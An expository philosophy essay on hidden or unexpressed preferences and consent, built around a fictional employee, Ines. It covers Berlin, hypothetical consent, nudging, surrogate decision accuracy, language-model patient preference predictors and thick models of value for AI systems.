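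This answer works because Samantha can say what she counts as a reason. The workaholic has never considered whether a full inbox is a reason to miss a family event. He may once have willed that his work come first and hidden this from himself, or he may have drifted into putting it first. He may feel the same at the office either way. If someone points out the pattern and he says, "Yes, the work matters more to me," he may be recognising an old commitment or making a new one. So even if commitments must be made, knowing this may not help him much in finding out whether he has one.

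Ines is closer to the workaholic than to Samantha, since she has never renounced any loyalty. She notices a customer's unanswered letter on a crowded desk, as the workaholic notices an email. This is good evidence of what sort of person she is, but weaker evidence that she has ever bound herself to the firm. If she learned about this tendency, she would also be free to start slowly changing it, as Samantha did.

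### Aims that come with acting at all

Some philosophers think certain aims bind everyone who acts, including people who have never heard of those aims. Korsgaard's argument begins with practical identities. People have many impulses, and because they can reflect, they must decide which to treat as reasons. They do this by asking which impulses fit the identities they value. Carving out such an identity is, she writes, "one of the inescapable tasks of human life". A person can give up being a teacher or even a friend, but Korsgaard argued that she needs some identity because of her humanity, her nature as a reflective being who needs reasons to act. So if she values any of her identities, she must also value her humanity. A man who lives for his football club would then be committed to the value of humanity without knowing it.

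Critics have questioned several steps in this argument. The man may need food to support his club, but he doesn't have to value himself as an eater. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) rejects Korsgaard's related claim that a person who forms an intention must identify herself with a principle she expects will still guide her when the time comes to act. If that claim is wrong, Ines can intend to sign without committing herself to any principle of staying.

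David Velleman proposed the more modest aim of understanding what one is doing. He imagined someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly has no idea why he is there and stops to think about it. Velleman took this to show that people want their actions to make sense to them, and that this desire influences everything they do on purpose, although they hardly ever notice it. In his view, the desire is part of what makes their behaviour action rather than mere movement. If so, everyone has a standing reason to do what would make sense in light of their motives and circumstances.

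Enoch replied in 2006 that a person could be content to be a *shmagent*, who does things that closely resemble actions but lacks whatever aim is essential to agency. Told that she doesn't count as an agent, she can ask why she should care. Enoch compared agency with chess. Even if nobody counts as playing chess unless she aims at checkmate, this gives her a reason to aim at checkmate only if she has a reason to play chess rather than a similar game in which she moves the pieces into pretty patterns.

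Defenders of these theories answer that agency is inescapable. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that a person can step back from a chess game and ask whether to go on playing, but can't step back from agency in this way, because considering whether to be an agent is already an exercise of agency. On this view, a shmagent who asks for a reason to care about reasons is already exercising agency.

Enoch was not persuaded, because someone whom kidnappers force to play chess for the rest of her life can't escape the game but may still have no reason to win. A defender of Ferrero's view can reply that she can be indifferent to chess because she has other concerns, whereas nobody has a standpoint outside agency from which to be indifferent to agency. This seems a good reply to anyone who asks the shmagent's question. But it shows only that nobody can deliberate about the aims of agency without already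 having them, not that those aims are worth having, and it might still be a misfortune to have them.

Even if the reply succeeds, an aim that everyone shares can't by itself give Ines a reason to stay at one particular firm. But Velleman's aim would give her some reason to find out about her hidden preference, because she can't make much sense of signing each spring while telling everyone that she wants to leave. She could tell herself that she signs for the salary, but that explanation would fail if she turned down a better-paid job. To understand why she signs, she needs to know her actual motives. If she discovers that she cares about the customers, she can go on signing and know why. But if she finds that she has been signing because of the afternoon her grandfather died, she may understand her choice and see that it no longer makes sense to sign.

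## Whether others may hold an agent to preferences it has not expressed

Ines's relatives have watched her sign every spring and blush over a forgotten customer. They may be right that she prefers to stay without knowing it, and that she would choose to stay if she thought about it long enough. They take a further step if they tell her that she has therefore already chosen the firm and ought to keep to that choice. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against a very similar step in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford.

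### The inference Berlin rejected

Berlin granted that one person may know what is good for another better than that person does. He also granted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened, and that this may even leave them freer in the end. But he thought this means at most that they would not resist if they were rational and as wise as the people coercing them.

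Berlin objected to the move from "he would choose this if he were wiser" to "he really does choose this", which some people justify by claiming that a man has a hidden rational self he may know nothing about. They then conclude that nobody is coercing him, however desperately he struggles, because he is getting what he has willed. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation" and thought it allowed people to bully and torture others in the name of their victims' "real" selves.

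Moving from "would choose" to "chooses" mistakes an idealised preference for an actual one. Ines's relatives need not make this mistake, because her signatures and her shame are evidence of something she may want now, whereas Berlin was describing a real self that conflicts with everything a person openly feels, does and says. But they would still be wrong to conclude that she had agreed to stay, because wanting something is different from agreeing to it. If a hungry man turns down a sandwich, pushing it into his mouth is coercion, however much he wanted to eat.

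### When silence counts as agreement

People can agree to things without saying so. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even by travelling freely on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

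Unlike a tacit preference, tacit consent is something a person does, by keeping quiet. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), gave the example of a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and they have all agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons thought silence could count in this way only under certain conditions:

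- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
- She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
- It is clear when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

Most residents of a country do not meet several of these conditions, since nobody has ever told them that staying would count as consent.

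Suppose Ines's uncle announces at a family dinner that she will of course run the firm when he retires, and Ines says nothing. She hasn't agreed to anything, because nobody has asked her a question, she has no reason to think that her silence will settle the matter, and she could object only by spoiling the evening. Her silence would be much closer to consent if her uncle had written to her in January, asked for any objections by March, and told her that he would turn down another candidate if she raised none.

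Each of her ten signatures is express consent to one year only. Her relatives might treat them as a sign that she would agree to an eleventh. But Simmons distinguished consent from conduct that merely shows a person *would* consent if asked, and for the eleventh year the signatures are at best such conduct. Her relatives would therefore need to show that what she would agree to can bind her.

### Whether a hypothetical contract is a contract

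Ronald Dworkin argued that people can't be held to an agreement just because they would have made it. John Rawls had argued for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. In a 1973 essay on Rawls, Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but discovered on Tuesday that it was valuable, a court could not fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin allowed that people's reasons for agreeing might show that some terms are fair, but then those reasons support the terms directly, and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

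Last spring, when Ines was still ashamed of forgetting Mr Duarte's order, she might have signed for ten years if anyone had asked. Nobody asked, so her family can't now hold her to the nine years that would have remained.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, accepts much of this but defends a limited role for what a person would have agreed to. He starts with a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to live. Doctors normally need consent to give one. It seems to matter that she would have consented if awake.

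Enoch states the objection that hypothetical consent does no work as an argument about what holds in virtue of what:

1. Suppose the doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent is idle.

His reply compares consent with solubility. Different substances dissolve in water because of different physical structures, but a biologist explaining how a cell absorbs one of them may need to know only that it dissolves. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible whichever reason she had, the best explanation may be that she would consent, since that is what the three cases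 have in common.

This reply shows only that hypothetical consent *could* matter. To find out when it does, Enoch compares several patients. A Christian Scientist refuses transfusions because of her faith, which she endorses and regards as part of who she is. Another patient refuses because he is terrified of needles, a fear he would like to be rid of.

| Patient | Awake? | Enoch's judgement about giving the transfusion |
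|---|---|---|
| Has no objection | No | Permissible |
| Afraid of needles | No | Permissible |
| Afraid of needles | Yes | Unsure |
| Christian Scientist | No | Unsure, but more troubling than for the unconscious anxious patient |
| Christian Scientist | Yes | Unsure, but more troubling than for the conscious anxious patient |

The unconscious Christian Scientist and the unconscious anxious man would both refuse if they woke up, so asking what they would say then doesn't distinguish them. Asking what they would say if they were fully rational may not either, since rationality might remove both her faith and his fear. Enoch thinks the difference lies in depth. The Christian Scientist's refusal comes from a commitment close to the core of her self, so overriding it is a kind of assault on her. What matters, then, is whether a person would consent under conditions that bring out the desires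 she identifies with and filter out some of those that feel alien to her.

### Two things that consent protects

Enoch defends some idealisation of consent, though he argued that theorists of well-being had no good reason to idealise people's desires. He applies the same test to both. An idealisation is legitimate if it still serves whatever made the actual thing important. Hypothetical water is no use to a thirsty man, because he wants water to drink. Whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on what actual consent is for.

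Enoch thinks autonomy protects two interests. *Non-alienation* is a person's interest in living by her own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is her interest in having the final say. If Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter holds on to it for the sake of his health, she doesn't threaten any deep commitment of his, but she overrules him about his own dinner, whatever he would have decided in other circumstances. Hypothetical consent can therefore serve non-alienation but never sovereignty. This also explains why "she would have agreed" can't excuse sex with someone who has refused, since sovereignty matters most there.

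The hardest case for Enoch is an unconscious Christian Scientist with a weak will who, if he woke up, would give in to his fear of death and ask for a blood transfusion. His deep commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch finds neither giving nor withholding it clearly right, and takes this as a sign that both considerations have some weight.

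Berlin's worry applies here too, because someone has to decide which of a patient's desires are deep. A doctor who thinks all religion is a kind of anxiety might decide that the Christian Scientist's faith is no deeper than the fear of needles. Enoch acknowledges that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments, but he sets such political problems aside. His account is safest when the evidence of depth comes from the patient herself, for example if she has told people about her faith for thirty years.

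Ines is awake, and where she works is her decision, so on Enoch's account her family can't substitute what she would agree to for her actual agreement, even if they are right about what she would agree to. The family also want more than his examples could justify, because the doctor wants *permission* to do something that would otherwise be wrong, whereas the family want Ines to *owe* them another year.

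The account gives more guidance about Ines if she can't speak. Suppose she is unconscious after an accident in the week her contract is due to lapse, and her cousin has legal authority to sign for her. If Ines would have signed only to avoid a quarrel, the fact that she would have signed counts for little, like the anxious man's refusal. If she would have signed because the customers matter to her, letting the contract lapse might go against a deep preference. But her wish to leave may be deep too, and she has stated that wish but not her loyalty. Her cousin could reasonably renew the contract for three months so that Ines could decide when she recovered.

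### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists have a similar dispute about people who can speak but may choose badly. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and firms should arrange options to steer people towards better choices without forbidding any. For example, a cafeteria can put the fruit before the cake. To avoid imposing their own tastes, they added that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But a customer may take whichever comes first and be equally happy with her lunch either way, in which case it is unclear which of her judgements the manager should respect.

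A common way to identify preferences a customer has not expressed is to ask what she would choose with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has stable preferences that don't depend on how the food is displayed, and the shell distorts them before she chooses. Psychologists have given no account of how such an inner agent would work. If a customer likes cake more when she sees it first, nothing shows that better reasoning would uncover a fixed preference. She might reason perfectly and still want whichever food she saw first, since wanting cake at the sight of it isn't a mistake in logic.

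Sunstein replied in a 2018 article titled "Better off, as judged by themselves". He thought the standard is clear in a great many cases. Some people already have a goal, and a nudge helps them reach it, as a signpost helps a traveller who wants the station. Others know they lack self-control, and a nudge helps them do what they say they want. He conceded that the standard gives no unique answer when people would be content with either result, or when the nudge changes what they will later say. In such cases he suggested looking at what informed people select when they have to choose actively, or asking directly which outcome is better for their welfare.

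Sunstein's reply succeeds for the traveller, without assuming a rational agent inside him, because the traveller has a goal that he could state. The reply is a little weaker for the self-control cases, because someone can admit that she eats too much cake without wanting the cafeteria to do anything about it. In the cases Sunstein conceded, people have no settled preference for a nudge to serve. His reply therefore supports acting on what people would readily say about themselves, but offers much less support for acting on a preference that only an economist can find.

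Other defenders deny that purification needs an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on the structural kind can look for a coherent version of someone's preferences without claiming that any part of her reached it by reasoning. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often revised their choices to fit rules they had accepted, which suggests that some people want this coherence. But as with the collector and her three stamps, there may be several ways to make a set of preferences coherent, and if the economist picks one, the result is partly the economist's choice.

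Suppose the family firm's accountant proposes that contracts renew automatically unless the employee objects by the end of March. This would save Ines an awkward signature. In June, she might well be equally content whether the contract had renewed or had lapsed and she had left, so the accountant can't use her later judgement to choose the default. Automatic renewal would also treat her silence as consent, so the accountant would at least have to meet Simmons's conditions and remind her in good time that doing nothing would count as agreeing.

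### Patients who cannot speak

Hospitals have to act every day on preferences that patients have not expressed. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Doctors resuscitate her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

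In many countries, a relative or other *surrogate* decides for a patient like S and should follow the standard of *substituted judgment*, choosing as the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed how well surrogates can do this. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so the studies used imaginary situations. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers.

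Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval, 63 to 72 per cent). According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, they were more accurate on questions about the patient's current health (79 per cent) than on questions about dementia (58 per cent), and a single informal conversation about the patient's wishes did not improve their predictions. Newer figures are similar, with median agreement of 71 per cent among the studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, though individual results ranged from 33 to 100 per cent.

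Percentages like these can flatter surrogates, because most patients may want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imaginary strokes, shows how. In one scenario, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment:

| | Patient would accept the drug | Patient would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted acceptance | 191 | 4 |
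| Surrogate predicted refusal | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96 per cent. But someone who knew none of these patients and always guessed "accept" would have been right about 195. Of the five patients who would have refused, the surrogates identified one. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance:

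κ = (actual − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, although the overall rate of agreement was 76.5 per cent. These low kappas matter because substituted judgment exists largely for patients with unusual wishes, since doctors could treat everyone else by doing what most people want.

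### Predicting a patient with a language model

Annette Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model, the *patient preference predictor*, could help. It would use survey data from a large population to estimate how treatment preferences vary with age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and so predict what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that a decision about S should rest on her own values, not on what other women in their twenties tend to say. The predictor might also be least reliable for people whose preferences are unusual for their demographic group.

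In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed taking an existing language model and training it further on an individual patient's emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. To capture values that people can't easily report, the patient could also make a series of choices that trade one consideration against another. Earp and colleagues call the resulting model a "digital psychological twin", which doctors and relatives could question about the patient's likely wishes.

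The proposal drew fifteen replies in one journal alone. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the published criticisms. Some critics worried that the model might fall back on the majority views in its original training data, which would be especially bad for the patients who refused the stroke drug. Others pointed out that people post flattering versions of themselves online. Earp and colleagues consider the first problem a technical one that testing could resolve. They respond to the second criticism that people also try to look good when they discuss their wishes with a doctor.

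Some critics doubted that a language model could understand the reasons behind a patient's preference. Earp and colleagues answer that a granddaughter may know, without knowing why, that her grandfather wants no treatment if he has less than a 25 per cent chance of recovering from a coma. They argue that using this information still respects his wishes. That seems right if he has told her his preference, but it is less clear if she has only inferred it, because reasons help to show whether a preference he stated about one illness extends to another.

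The evidence on accuracy is still thin. Earp and colleagues report that in 2025 Georg Starke and others tested a preliminary predictor, which used a different kind of machine learning, and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, close to the usual figure for surrogates. They also cite a study in which language models simulated 1,052 people after long interviews about their lives. The models scored about 85 per cent on a social survey, and Earp and colleagues suggest that similar accuracy in medicine would far surpass most surrogates. But that score is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, for example, the models would have matched them on only 68 per cent of questions.

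People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A model that was right about S last year could therefore be wrong about her now.

The philosopher Ben Schwan raised the more basic question of whether the model should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the latter. They say that doctors shouldn't withhold an injection just because a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. Enoch takes the same view of his anxious patient.

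Though attractive, this answer makes the model much harder to test. The usual test compares a prediction with what a patient says she would choose. If the model predicts yes and the patient says no, the model may be wrong, or she may have said no out of a fear she doesn't endorse. To tell which, researchers would need an independent measure of her values. They could ask her to reflect on the mismatch, but the questioning might partly shape her answer. Without such a check, developers could describe any error as insight and use the model to make the inference Berlin forbids.

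### Accuracy is not authority

Suppose a hospital had a predictor that was never wrong. A doctor reads that a patient in the waiting room would agree to an operation, so he anaesthetises her without asking and operates. Although she would have agreed, she can still complain that the decision was hers to make, and the accuracy of the prediction does not answer that complaint.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question in substituted judgment, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that others should act on that decision. A better predictor helps only with the factual question. That help may matter a great deal when a patient is unconscious, because nobody can ask her and she still has an interest in living by her own commitments. But whoever acts on the prediction still needs the standing to do so, and may need to weigh the prediction against other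 considerations.

Surrogates seem to feel this strongly. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what she would have wanted. They may not be unusual, since *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. So a wife whose decision differs from what her husband would have chosen may have known his wishes but put his well-being first.

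A patient can also give someone authority for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A man may want his wife to decide for him because she will have to live with the decision. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that 21.8 per cent of patients continued to put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. A relative's authority therefore seems to depend partly on being well informed for most people, but not for about a fifth.

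Patients may also care how others find out what they want, an objection to predictors raised by the philosopher Jakob Mainz. Someone might accept a decision based on her sister's memories but object to the same decision based on her old emails. Earp and colleagues suggest that their model could predict these preferences too, but searching a woman's emails to learn whether she would mind is somewhat circular. Their better suggestion is to ask people in advance, and to let them exclude particular sources or refuse the model altogether. In later work they add that the model should only advise, and that relatives and doctors should remain responsible for the decision. That may be hard to maintain, since a tired family given a confident answer by a machine may feel they need a special reason to disagree with it.

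### Recording why someone wants something

Software increasingly acts on people's behalf and needs a way to represent what they want. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that rankings of options do this poorly. A ranking can show that a man puts his career before his friends, but not whether he does so from ambition or under pressure from others. A system that learns the ranking from his behaviour will treat an addiction, a passing fashion and a lifelong commitment alike.

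Economists have tried to fix preference rankings by adding meta-preferences, or by discarding choices that people make because of addiction or error. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must still decide what counts as full information or as an error, and that a ranking can't supply the answer. They are also dissatisfied with values written as ordinary text, such as "be fair", because the words leave too much open in new situations.

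They propose instead *thick models of value*, which would record how a person's values support one another and why she holds them, for example that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. Such a model should help a system separate values from impulses, represent shared commitments, and apply a person's values in situations she has never considered. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant about health, and the assistant works out that she cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

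A record like this would help Ines. An assistant that read only "Prefers staying to leaving" would conclude that it should renew her contract, but if it read "Wants the old customers to be well treated, because they have relied on the firm for thirty years", it would see that a good successor might do just as well. Ines could also correct the second record more easily, since she could accept that she cares about the customers and deny that this has anything to do with staying.

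Thick models still need an outside judgement about what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want them to capture what *most people* would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and to separate these from tastes, fads and addictions. If a man has built his life around collecting bus tickets, the system might classify his deepest commitment as a taste. Edelman and colleagues also concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

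A richer description of a person's preferences also carries no more authority than a ranking of them. If an assistant infers from ten years of Ines's letters that she is loyal to the firm's customers, that is a prediction she has not yet agreed with. When the contract arrives, the assistant could show her the passages behind this conclusion and ask whether it has understood them. It could also draft a reply proposing that she stay for one more year to train a successor, but it should not send the reply until she has read it.
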